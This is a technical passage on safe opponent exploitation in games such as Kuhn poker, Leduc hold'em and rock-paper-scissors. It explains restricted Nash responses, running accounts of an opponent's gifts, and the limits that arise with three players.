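Reducing risk usually means winning less from the modelled opponent, so the player has to decide how much risk to accept. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) call a strategy ε-safe if its average result is never more than ε below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. This means its exploitability is at most ε. When ε = 0, only equilibrium strategies qualify. For a larger ε, the player chooses an ε-safe best response, which is the ε-safe strategy that wins the most from the modelled opponent.

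A simpler way to limit risk is to toss a biased coin before each hand and play a best response on heads and an equilibrium strategy on tails. Johanson and Bowling use this method as a baseline in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009). If the coin lands heads 10 percent of the time, the player gets 10 percent of the best response's gain and takes on at most 10 percent of its exploitability.

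Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player can do better than the coin. Suppose again that the opponent throws rock 40 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly. Paper then gains 0.1 on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.1. A player who starts from equal thirds should therefore replace some of the scissors with paper and keep rock at one third. Using the coin also replaces some of the rock with paper, which gains only half as much and makes the player more vulnerable to scissors.

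| Exploitability allowed | Safest mix of rock, paper and scissors | Gain from this mix | Gain from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 1.00 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The player gets two thirds of the gain from the first third of the risk. After that, the player has no scissors left to replace and has to give up rock, which yields less gain for the same added risk.

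McCracken and Bowling tested their approach only in rock-paper-scissors. The approach requires searching through all the ε-safe strategies, which Johanson and colleagues describe as infeasible even for moderately sized games.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues found a way to get ε-safe best responses from an ordinary equilibrium calculation. They imagine a player who knows an older version of an opposing program and expects the new version to play 75 percent of hands in the same way. The player wants to exploit those hands without being defenceless in the other 25 percent. The method has four steps:

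1. Build a model of the opponent's strategy.
2. Choose a probability p, such as 0.75.
3. Define a modified game that starts with a hidden draw. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise the opponent plays freely. The opponent knows the result of the draw and the player doesn't.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game, for example with counterfactual regret minimisation. The player's side of it is the restricted Nash response.

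At p = 0 the opponent is always free, so the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. At p = 1 the result is a best response to the model. For values of p in between, the free opponent is more dangerous than an ordinary equilibrium player, because they know the player is trying to exploit the model and they attack any weakness this creates.

Suppose a model of a Kuhn poker opponent always calls a bet with the queen. If p is below 1/3, the free opponent can cancel out the model's extra calls by calling less often. At p = 1/4, for example, the free opponent calls with one queen in nine, which brings the overall rate down to the balanced one third. The player then has nothing to exploit and uses an ordinary equilibrium strategy.

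If p is above 1/3, the opponent calls too often with the queen overall, even if the free opponent never calls with it. The player should then stop bluffing with the jack and always bet the king. The player should also call with the queen 2/3 of the time, because the free opponent would punish any other rate. For every p between 1/3 and 1, the result is the safer of the two exploiters in the first table. At p = 1 there is no free opponent, so the calculation no longer favors the safer exploiter.

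### Why no equally safe strategy wins more

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response wins at least as much from the model as any other strategy with the same or lower exploitability. To see why, let m be the model. The free opponent always chooses the reply that hurts the player most, which holds a strategy s to v − ex(s). The average result of s in the modified game is therefore

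p × u(s, m) + (1 − p) × (v − ex(s)).

The restricted Nash response maximizes this total, so no other strategy can win more from the model without being more exploitable. A strategy that won more and was no more exploitable would have a larger first term and a second term at least as large, so its total would exceed the maximum.

The same total also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy wins at least v from any opponent, so its total is at least v, and the restricted response must match this. If g is the restricted response's gain over v against the model, then

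p × g − (1 − p) × ex(s) ≥ 0, which gives ex(s) ≤ g × p/(1 − p).

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out this bound in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. At p = 1/2, for example, the player never risks more than the expected gain. In the Kuhn example, the bound just above p = 1/3 is half of the 1/9 gain, or 1/18, which equals the exploitability of the response.

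The bound holds even if the real opponent plays nothing like the model, because g is the gain against the model. A wrong model can reduce the player's winnings but can't raise the strategy's exploitability above the limit.

A player can't always reach a particular ε by adjusting p. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is equal thirds when p is below 5/6, the mix with 67 percent paper when p is between 5/6 and about 95 percent, and always paper when p is higher. A player who wants an exploitability of 0.1 can toss a coin to choose between the first two strategies, which produces the mix in the first row of that table. Full poker has far more decisions, so adjusting p usually gives much finer control over ε.

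### Results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted responses in a simplified version of limit hold'em with about 6.45 billion game states. Computing each response took less than a day on one processor. For two of their target programs, PsOpti4 and A80, they varied p and plotted each response's winnings from the model against its exploitability. Both curves rose steeply at first and then flattened, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player could greatly reduce risk by giving up a little exploitation.

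*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives figures for a similar curve in Leduc hold'em. Against a player who called far too often, the response at p = 0.5 earned 46 percent of the best response's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability. Almost none of the gain was available at low risk against an opponent who was only slightly off equilibrium.

Johanson and colleagues then chose p for each target so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 mbb/hand. They repeated the tournament in which plain best responses had lost to most opponents. The table shows winnings in mbb/hand. The last two columns give each response's worst result against any of the eight programs.

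| Target | CFR5 wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response's worst result | Best response's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | −23 | −231 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | −28 | −97 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | −45 | −701 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | −29 | −557 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | −20 | −89 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | −24 | −109 |
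| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | −11 | −50 |

Against A60 and A80, the restricted responses won far less than the best responses but six to seven times as much as CFR5, the near-equilibrium program. Against the three S programs, they won about as much as the best responses. The response to S1239 won slightly more, which is possible because the "best responses" were approximations. Four of the seven restricted responses also averaged more than CFR5 across the whole field.

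A player needs much less confidence in the opponent's identity to use a restricted response than to use a best response. If the other seven programs are equally likely, the restricted response to A60 is better than CFR5 when the chance of facing A60 is above 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best response. For PsOpti4 the threshold falls from 69 percent to 31 percent, and for S2298 from 80 percent to 23 percent. But a player who is more than about 23 percent sure of facing A60 should use the best response, because A60's mistakes are so large and none of the other programs was designed to exploit that response.

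Restricted responses were also less affected by small errors in the opponent model. The restricted response built for S1399 won 105 mbb/hand against the very similar S1239, 6 less than the one built for S1239 itself. With plain best responses, the same mismatch reduced winnings by 31 mbb/hand.

The most realistic test used opponents that the researchers hadn't modelled. They replaced the earlier team's four best responses with restricted responses to the same programs, then played the new team against BluffBot and Monash, which other developers had entered in a 2006 computer poker competition. The best responses had done poorly against these two programs, but the restricted responses won more from them than CFR5 did. This suggests that restricted responses exploit weaknesses that many programs share, though two opponents are a small sample.

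### When the model rests on few hands

These responses used models built from about five million hands with all the cards visible. Johanson and Bowling tested what happens with less data. Their target resembled Orange, a program that had played in the First Man-Machine Poker Championship. The target was close to equilibrium but too aggressive, and no response in the simplified game could win more than 28 mbb/hand from it.

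With fewer than about 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the restricted response more exploitable and also less profitable against the real opponent. Some responses did worse than an equilibrium strategy. The model still defaulted to a call wherever it had no data, so the response was partly exploiting a tendency to call that the opponent didn't have. Where the model had only a few observations, its frequencies were unreliable. As with PsOpti4, even a million hands of the target playing itself were no use.

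Using a single probability p that the opponent follows the model assumes the model is equally reliable at every decision. But a player may have thousands of observations of an opponent's first action and none of how the opponent responds to a third raise on the final round. Johanson and Bowling's data biased response therefore gives each decision its own probability. Where there is no data, the probability is zero, so the player prepares for the worst the opponent could do there instead of relying on a guess.

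The researchers compared several rules for setting these probabilities from n, the number of times they had seen the opponent make the decision. One rule raises the probability steadily until n reaches 10. Another sets it to n/(s + n) for some constant s. Both can be scaled down by a maximum confidence, which controls the overall risk as p does.

The second rule is closely related to the imaginary-hands formula, which gives the observed frequency a weight of n/(s + n) when the starting belief counts as s hands. The second rule doesn't require the player to choose a starting belief. Johanson and Bowling prove that, with the maximum confidence set to 1, the response has the best worst case over all starting beliefs worth up to s hands at each decision.

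For example, suppose a caller in the final-round game has folded 12 times out of 20, and s is 20. The model gets a weight of one half, so the caller's true folding rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. This range includes 50 percent, so the bettor keeps playing the balanced strategy. After 120 folds out of 200, the weight is 10/11 and the lowest possible rate is 54.5 percent, so the bettor should bluff with every worthless hand. If the caller keeps folding 60 percent of the time, the bettor switches after 100 observations.

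In limit hold'em, the rule that builds up confidence over 10 observations worked with any amount of data. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, the responses gained very little, but they became only marginally more exploitable as long as the maximum confidence was below 1. Data from the target playing against itself also became useful, although less so than data from matches against a program that never folded. A rule that trusted the model fully after a single observation still did badly, so the player had to discount small samples as well as drop the "always call" assumption.

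All of these experiments recorded both players' cards in every hand. A human player, who sees few of the opponent's cards, would need more hands to reach the same confidence.

### Recalculating during play

Restricted and data biased responses cover the whole game, so the player has to solve it again whenever the opponent model changes. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, sped this up by going through a sample of the game in each repetition instead of all of it. A more drastic solution is to compute a complete strategy in advance, called a blueprint, and then recalculate only the rest of the current hand.

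*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called Safe Exploitation Search. When the program reaches a new situation, it estimates the opponent's range from their earlier actions. It then looks for a strategy that improves on both the blueprint's average result against the estimated range and its result against whichever hand is worst for the player. A setting α between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the estimated range gets.

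The program uses the model only to estimate the range and assumes the opponent plays perfectly from then on, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the model. In one test with a slightly inaccurate model, raising α from 0 to 1 less than doubled the program's exploitability. When the program also relied on the model to predict the opponent's later actions, its exploitability rose more than thirtyfold and it lost heavily to the opponent it was meant to exploit. Safe Exploitation Search won the most at α = 0.3, about a fifth more than with no exploitation, but at α = 1 it won about a third less than with none.

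The method's safety guarantee depends on how far the estimated range is from the equilibrium range. If the estimate makes some hand twice as likely as in equilibrium, the formula bounds exploitability only for α below 1/3. Milec and colleagues criticise the method for this and for ignoring the opponent's later mistakes. In their Leduc tests, the method won only slightly more than the most profitable equilibrium strategy.

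Milec and colleagues' own method computes a restricted Nash response a few actions at a time. It uses the opponent model for those actions and a "value function" to estimate the result of equilibrium play after them. The main difficulty is tracking the risk, because standard search methods assume that the player's earlier actions came from a sound strategy, and an exploiter has already departed from one. In a small example where the true worst-case loss was 3 units, one standard method estimated it at 3.5 and another at 2. Milec and colleagues avoid these errors by including the earlier parts of the hand in each calculation, so the calculations get longer as the hand goes on.

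With a perfect value function, the response's exploitability is at most g × p/(1 − p), where g is the gain, the same limit as for an ordinary restricted response. In Leduc hold'em at p = 0.5, where this limit equals the gain, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. With an approximate value function, though, its exploitability could exceed its gain against opponents close to equilibrium.

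Milec and colleagues also played full no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, a public program often used as a benchmark. They won 1,774 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 137, which is more than twice what a player loses by folding every hand. An earlier method won 1,388. But they used the unrestricted version, which computes a best response with no limit on risk, and their model of Slumbot was its actual strategy. The result therefore shows how exploitable Slumbot was, but doesn't test the restricted version in the full game.

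Ge and colleagues propose a different standard, adaptation safety, which requires only that the adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the blueprint. Their reason is that nobody can compute an exact equilibrium of a large game, so every practical blueprint is somewhat exploitable. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint throws paper half the time and the other options a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4. Against an opponent who always throws scissors, the player can switch to throwing rock half the time and the other options a quarter each. The exploitability is still 1/4, but the average result improves from −1/4 to +1/4.

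Their program, OX-Search, also recalculates the rest of the hand against an estimated range. It accepts a new strategy only if no hand the opponent could hold does better against it than against the blueprint, assuming perfect play from then on. This ensures adaptation safety however wrong the estimate is, and the player has no risk setting to choose. In Leduc and Flop Hold'em, a version of hold'em that ends after the flop, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint at every level of error tested. It won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc and more in Flop Hold'em. A restricted response did better than OX-Search in Leduc when the model was nearly right. The opponents were all close to equilibrium, so the differences were several mbb/hand.

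Adaptation safety allows less exploitation as the blueprint improves. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, the adapted strategy must also be an equilibrium strategy, so it can profit from gifts but not from wrong frequencies.

All of these search methods miss some of the opponent's mistakes because they assume perfect play beyond the point where the search stops. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) replaces this assumption with the opponent model. At that point, the player chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, while the modelled opponent keeps following the model. The free opponent remains in the calculation as a safeguard. In poker and Battleship, this method more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes came late.

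### Checking the risk before playing

In a small game, a program can compute any strategy's exploitability exactly, and Li and Huang's program does so before adopting a new strategy. It counts the opponent's actions and treats an action's frequency as a mistake only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play. Even then, it assumes the smallest mistake consistent with the evidence. It computes restricted responses for several values of p and rejects any whose exploitability exceeds a fixed limit.

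In 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the program was gaining an average of 0.209 chips per hand by the end, and its exploitability never exceeded 0.150. Choosing by coin toss between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model gained slightly more, 0.227, but exploitability reached 2.04, over 13 times the budget. The budget also limited the program's losses to an opponent that played badly until the program responded, then switched to a best response against it. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

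This protection made the program slow to exploit its opponents. A best response with full knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times what the program gained. Twelve of the opponents made small errors spread over many decisions. The program found something to exploit in only one of them within 800 hands, and in seven within 5,000. The exact check takes about three thousandths of a second in Leduc, but it isn't practical in full no-limit hold'em.

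The budget also applies to each hand separately. An opponent who kept finding the best reply could win up to 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 chips over an 800-hand match, unless the player reduced the budget after losses.

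## Can a player exploit over a whole match and keep the guaranteed result?

Limiting the risk of each hand doesn't stop losses from adding up over a match. Equilibrium play, by contrast, guarantees an expected total of at least T times the value of the game over T hands, whatever the opponent does. A method of playing a match is "safe" if it guarantees the same minimum expected total.

When Ganzfried and Sandholm published their opponent-modelling program in 2011, they conjectured that no exploiter could be safe in this sense, because every strategy outside equilibrium can itself be exploited and the opponent might do so at once. They disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), which showed that a player who has gained from an opponent's mistakes can risk that gain in later hands and still expect at least the value of the game overall.

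### Where the spare winnings come from

These gains have to come from the opponent's gifts, which are mistakes that lose money against at least one equilibrium strategy. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) gives the condition in terms of best responses. Safe exploitation is possible when the player has at least one equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response.

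Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Every throw averages 0 against the equilibrium strategy of playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so every opposing strategy is a best response. Even against an opponent who always throws rock, an equilibrium player has no expected profit to risk later.

Matching pennies has the same problem. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. If the first player moves a fraction λ of the way from equilibrium to the best response against the opponent's predicted choice, the player averages λ if the prediction is right and −λ if the opponent always makes the other choice. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy offers a better trade-off in this game.

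Kuhn poker does have gifts, such as calling a bet with the jack or folding the king. A first player who uses the equilibrium strategy with a = 1/3 gains from both.

### The running account

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method keeps an account, k, of what the opponent has given away. It works as follows:

1. Start with k = 0.
2. Before each hand, choose a strategy s whose exploitability is at most k. When k is 0, this must be an equilibrium strategy.
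3. After the hand, find the opposing strategy t′ that does best against s among those that make the plays just observed with the card the opponent held.
4. Add u(s, t′) − v to the account and repeat.

In the third step, the player assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that didn't come up, so only the observed plays can add to the account.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker faces an opponent who calls bets with the jack. The player starts with the equilibrium strategy at a = 1/3, always betting the king, bluffing with a third of the jacks and checking the queen. An opponent who calls with the jack but otherwise plays perfectly loses 1/6 of a chip per hand. The first such call therefore adds 1/6, or 3/18, to the account.

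The best response to this opponent also bets every queen. When the opponent has the king and plays well, the queen then loses 2 chips instead of an average of 5/3, a difference of 1/3 of a chip. One deal in six has these cards, so the exploitability is 1/18 of a chip. The balance in the account is large enough to cover this. The table shows six hands, with amounts in eighteenths of a chip.

| Hand | Player's strategy | Opponent's play | Change | Account |
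|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium | Folds the queen to a bet | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Equilibrium | Calls a bet with the jack | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | Also bets the queen | Calls a bet with the king | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | Also bets the queen | Folds the jack to a bet | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | Also bets the queen | Calls a bet with the jack | +5 | 6 |
| 6 | Also bets the queen | Calls a bet with the king | −1 | 5 |

While the player deviates, each hand without a visible mistake by the opponent reduces the account by 1/18. If the opponent never calls with the jack again, the account reaches zero after five more hands and the player returns to equilibrium. If the opponent always calls with the jack, the account grows by an average of 1/18 per hand and the player can keep betting the queen.

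The account never goes negative, because s never does worse than k below the value of the game. On average, the opponent's real strategy does no better against s than t′ does, so the player's expected winnings above the value are at least the amount recorded in the account. Over T hands, the expected total is therefore at least Tv plus the expected final balance, and so at least Tv. This holds even if the opponent knows the method and changes strategy after every hand.

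Faking a weakness is also less useful against this method. In the final-round game, folding too often adds nothing to a balanced bettor's account, so the bettor doesn't change strategy. To tempt the player away from equilibrium, the opponent first has to make mistakes that lose money.

### Why lucky winnings don't count

It would be simpler to use the chips won so far as the account, but this isn't safe. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws equal thirds in the first round. If they win, they risk the point by throwing paper in the second, and otherwise they throw equal thirds again. An opponent who knows this throws scissors in the second round. The three equally likely first results lead to these averages over the two rounds:

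| First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Win, +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tie, 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
| Loss, −1 | 0 on average | −1 |

The player loses an average of 1/3 over the two rounds. In a fair game, luck produces wins and losses equally often, so a player who then loses any winnings is left with only the losses.

The running account removes this luck by averaging over the deals. In the Kuhn example, a player who bets the king wins 2 chips whether the queen or the jack calls. The queen's call adds nothing to the account at equilibrium, and the jack's call adds only 1/6.

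This makes the account greatly understate the gain. An opponent who always calls with the jack gives the equilibrium player an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. But the call occurs in only one hand in six, so the account grows by an average of 1/36 of a chip per hand, a sixth of the true gain.

The account can run out while an exploit is profitable. Suppose the account holds 3/18 from an earlier gift, and the opponent now always calls with the queen but makes no other mistake. The player responds with the safer of the two Kuhn exploiters described earlier, which gains 1/9 per hand and has an exploitability of 1/18. The opponent calls the king with a queen in one hand in six, which adds 2/18 to the account, and each of the other hands subtracts 1/18. The account therefore shrinks by an average of 1/36 per hand. The player can't treat the earlier calls as evidence about the other hands, because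 the guarantee has to hold against an opponent who may change strategy at any time.

Jeary and Turrini's version of the rule also assumes that the player sees the opponent's card after every hand. If folded cards stay hidden, the player can't tell a folded king from a folded jack, and so can't count folding the king as a mistake.

### Spending gifts at once or saving them

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed several ways to use the account. In one, "risk what you've won in expectation", the player always chooses the most profitable strategy that the account can cover. With 1/36 of a chip in the account, the player in the first Kuhn example could bet with a queen half the time. In a second, the player stays at equilibrium until the account can cover a full best response. In a third, the player saves the gifts until they can cover best responses in all the remaining hands.

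Jeary and Turrini compared adapted versions of all three in enlarged forms of Kuhn poker. The table gives results, in chips per hand, from a game with four bet sizes. The program always played first and started from a strategy very close to equilibrium. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times. The value of the game is −0.0556.

| Method | Random opponent | Nearly balanced opponent | Opponent who turns strong |
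|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | 0.2389 | −0.0269 | −0.0176 |
| Save until the end | 0.3206 | −0.0265 | −0.0287 |
| Wait for a full best response | 0.4453 | −0.0175 | −0.0071 |
| Spend at once | 0.5826 | −0.0097 | 0.0024 |

The nearly balanced opponent kept its probabilities within 0.2 of an approximate equilibrium. The last opponent played at random for 100 hands and then used a best response for the other 900.

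Spending at once did best against all three opponents. It also did best in a version with six cards and one bet size, where it won 0.2701 from the random opponent, compared with 0.2017 for waiting and 0.1407 for equilibrium play. Waiting has a practical advantage, because an ordinary best response takes much less computation than the best strategy within a risk limit.

When the opponent turned strong, saving gifts until the end did worse than never exploiting. That opponent had given most of its gifts in the first 100 hands, and the program spent them after the weakness had gone. Jeary and Turrini note that the original version had the same problem. The guarantee covers the value of the game, but not the extra winnings that an equilibrium player would have kept, so a safe exploiter can finish behind an equilibrium player who faced the same opponent.

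### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

The player needs at least one exact equilibrium strategy to play when the account is empty, but in large versions of poker, players have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini solve this by measuring the account against the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy rather than against the value of the game. This guarantees that exploitation won't push the player's expected result below that worst case.

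Under this rule, even rock-paper-scissors has something like gifts. The earlier player, who throws paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, has a worst case of −1/4 per round. If the opponent throws rock, this player averages +1/4 and adds the difference, 1/2, to the account. A player using the exact equilibrium strategy would add nothing.

A worse starting strategy therefore gives the player more room to exploit. Jeary and Turrini took an equilibrium strategy from three-card Kuhn poker and stretched it to fit the six-card game, where its worst case was −0.0978 instead of −0.0611. Against the random opponent, it won 0.0356 chips per hand without exploitation and 0.4813 when it used that room at once, compared with 0.2701 for the program that started close to equilibrium.

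Because its guarantee was weaker, the stretched strategy lost more against the opponent who turned strong. It lost 0.0472 per hand even with exploitation, compared with 0.0352 for the better starting strategy. The method also has to calculate the worst case of every strategy it considers. Jeary and Turrini argue that this can work in much larger games, but they tested it only in small ones.

### Exploiting an opponent who gives no gifts

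A player who accepts a small total expected loss can start exploiting without waiting for gifts. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with an allowance of 0.1 and expects rock. Moving 0.1 of probability from scissors to paper risks 0.1 and wins 0.2 if the opponent throws rock. The allowance then grows to 0.3, and moving 0.3 of probability in the next round wins 0.6 if the opponent throws rock again. If the opponent throws scissors in the first round instead, the player loses the allowance and returns to equal thirds, with a total expected loss of 0.1.

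A player with a one-off allowance can lose it early and have nothing left for exploiting later mistakes. McCracken and Bowling's 2004 rule updates the allowance after every round. The player adds the expected gain or loss from the opponent's observed action, as in the running account, plus a small free amount f(t) in round t. The average of these free amounts must approach zero as the number of rounds grows without limit.

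In their experiments, McCracken and Bowling used f(t) = β/t for a constant β. With β = 0.1, the free amounts total about 0.52 after 100 rounds and 0.98 after 10,000. The possible average loss per round falls from about 0.005 to 0.0001, but the possible total loss keeps growing without bound. The method is therefore safe only in the limit of an endless match. Jeary and Turrini consider this its main theoretical drawback, since real matches are finite.

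*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to keep the total loss fixed while still allowing later exploitation. It compares two approaches. Minimax play uses the equilibrium strategy in every round. Regret minimisation learns from results and eventually does almost as well as the best fixed strategy, but on its own it can first lose an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

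Their program mixes the two approaches. It starts by giving the learner so little weight that the program can lose at most 1 unit relative to equilibrium play over the whole first phase. It doubles the weight and restarts the learner only when the estimated results show that the equilibrium strategy is doing badly. By then, the program has gained at least 1 unit over equilibrium play, so it can risk 2 in the next phase, and after gaining 2 there, it can risk 4. Earlier gains always cover all but 1 unit of the new risk.

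Against any opponent and over any number of rounds, the program's expected loss is at most 1 unit more than an equilibrium player's. This assumes payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so in rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the limit is 2 points. Against an exploitable opponent who doesn't react to the program's play, the program's winnings also grow in proportion to the length of the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method has no such guarantee on winnings.

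The proof requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action with at least some probability δ, because otherwise the player might never learn what an unused action would earn. The smaller δ is, the longer the learning can take. Müller and colleagues also prove that any method that limits the loss to a constant must, in some cases, fall behind the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

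The delay can be long. With the settings used in the proof, a program playing 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors starts by giving the learner about 0.2 percent of the weight. Against an opponent who always throws rock, it would double that weight about every 1,800 rounds, and the learner would still have only about 7 percent at the end.

No equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker uses every action. Müller and colleagues therefore restricted their program to the actions that its equilibrium strategy uses. The loss limit still holds, but the program can never bet the queen as first player, even though that bet is part of the best response to an opponent who calls with the jack.

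Tests of the program ran for 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, with the players sharing both seats. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the jack, equilibrium play won nothing extra. The program won about as much as equilibrium play at first, then began to exploit the bluffs almost as well as possible. The learner on its own also exploited them, but only after losing money while it explored. Against an opponent who acted at random in a fifth of the rounds, the program did only slightly better than equilibrium play.

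A weaker guarantee allows a small chance of failure. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes the opponent with a set of strategies that very probably includes the true one. The player's expected result then stays above the value of the game with high probability.

### A fixed risk on every hand

Li and Huang instead set a fixed limit of 0.15 chips per hand on the program's possible losses, whether or not the opponent has given any gifts. The program can therefore respond to wrong frequencies as soon as it has enough evidence, but its possible losses add up over the match.

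Their version of Leduc hold'em uses three ranks in two suits. Each player puts in 1 chip before the deal. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two raises per round. Besides the twelve opponents with small errors, another twelve played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand.

The gain of 0.209 chips per hand reported earlier, out of a possible 1.169, came from exploiting 13 of these 24 opponents. A more cautious program tested possible exploits on a tenth of its hands and fully adopted an exploit only after it had clearly won money. That program gained 0.034 chips per hand and lost to three opponents, because it kept spending chips on inconclusive tests. None of the rival methods used a running account of gifts, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of limit allows more exploitation.

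Li and Huang also used three opponents that changed strategy during the match. One computed a best response every time the program changed strategy. In its worst hand, the program had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, which matched the exploitability it had calculated beforehand. Without the limit, the same program lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent played well for 400 hands before starting to make large mistakes. The earlier hands delayed the program's response, and it kept playing the equilibrium strategy. The third was the deceptive opponent described earlier. Against all three, the program never used a strategy with an exploitability above 0.069, less than half the limit.

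The need for evidence reduced the program's winnings much more than these opponents did. If an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference. An 800-hand match gave it only 40 to 155 observations of each type of situation. Even over 5,000 hands, the program lost about 0.002 chips per hand to two of the opponents that made small errors.

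Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they occur in rare situations. In a bigger, five-rank version of Leduc, three opponents blundered in one such situation, and a best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each. The program gained nothing in 800 hands because the situation didn't come up often enough.

A player can look for such mistakes by steering the game towards situations where they might occur. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies how to do this without exceeding a fixed risk per hand. Because folded cards stay hidden, Guo's program sometimes plays so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold reaches a showdown. How often the opponent receives each hand is known, so the program can subtract the hands shown from the total to work out which ones the opponent folded.

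The number of hands this takes depends on how often the player can reach the situation within the risk limit. If an equilibrium strategy never reaches it, then for small permitted losses, how often the player can reach it is proportional to the permitted loss. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the number of hands needed. Halving the acceptable error in the estimate quadruples it. In a test against an opponent who folded too often in the final round, these deliberate showdowns raised the program's guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692, using a million hands.

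## Does the guarantee hold with more players, a house fee or an approximate solution?

The guarantee behind the word "unexploitable" assumes two players, no house fee, chips with a fixed cash value and an exact equilibrium. Most real games don't meet all of these conditions.

### A third player

With two players, whatever one loses through a mistake goes to the other. With three, one player's mistake can also lose money for an opponent who did nothing wrong, and the third player gains what both lose. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are waiting for the last card in a limit game. Ann has the best hand and bets 1 unit, and Bob calls, which brings the pot to 8 units. Bob has a 20 percent chance of drawing a winning card. Carl has a 10 percent chance, with different cards, and must now call or fold. The table shows each player's average result from this point, assuming no more betting after Carl's decision.

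| Player | Carl folds | Carl calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% of 8 = 6.4 | 70% of 9 = 6.3 | −0.1 |
| Bob | 20% of 8 = 1.6 | 20% of 9 = 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Carl | 0 | 10% of 9, minus 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

Carl's mistaken call costs Ann as much as it costs him, and Bob gains what they both lose. This can happen even if Ann plays an equilibrium strategy. It is an exception to Sklansky's rule that you gain when opponents misplay their hands.

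An equilibrium player can do much worse in a simpler game. Ann, Bob and Carl each choose heads or tails. If one choice differs from the other two, the player who made it collects 1 from each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random, each player averages 0 and nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose Bob always chooses heads. Carl's best response is to always choose tails. Ann still chooses at random, so she matches one of them every round and loses 1. Bob and Carl each win 2 half the time and lose 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Carl's response to Bob's predictable play therefore harms Ann and benefits Bob. Ann can't avoid the loss by changing strategy, because either choice matches someone. Neither Bob nor Carl can gain by changing strategy, so this is another equilibrium, in which Ann gets −1 instead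 of 0. The game therefore has no single value that an equilibrium strategy could guarantee.

Strategies from different equilibria can also fail to form an equilibrium when combined. In one equilibrium, Ann chooses heads and Bob chooses tails. In another, Bob chooses heads and Carl chooses tails, and in a third, Carl chooses heads and Ann chooses tails. If each player follows the equilibrium that assigns them heads, all three choose heads, and any of them could win 2 by switching.

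The same problems occur in three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a third player and a fourth card to the original game. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) derives a family of equilibria in which the first player always checks at the start. The table gives average results in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand.

| Strategies | First player | Second player | Third player |
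|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium where the second player never bets | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Equilibrium where the second player bets the best card and a quarter of the two worst | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Second and third players follow different equilibria | −2 | −3 | +5 |

The second player can move 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third by switching from the first equilibrium to the second, without changing their own profit. The first player cannot reduce this loss by changing strategy. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) found that one player can also transfer profit between the other two in an even smaller game, if the pot is large enough.

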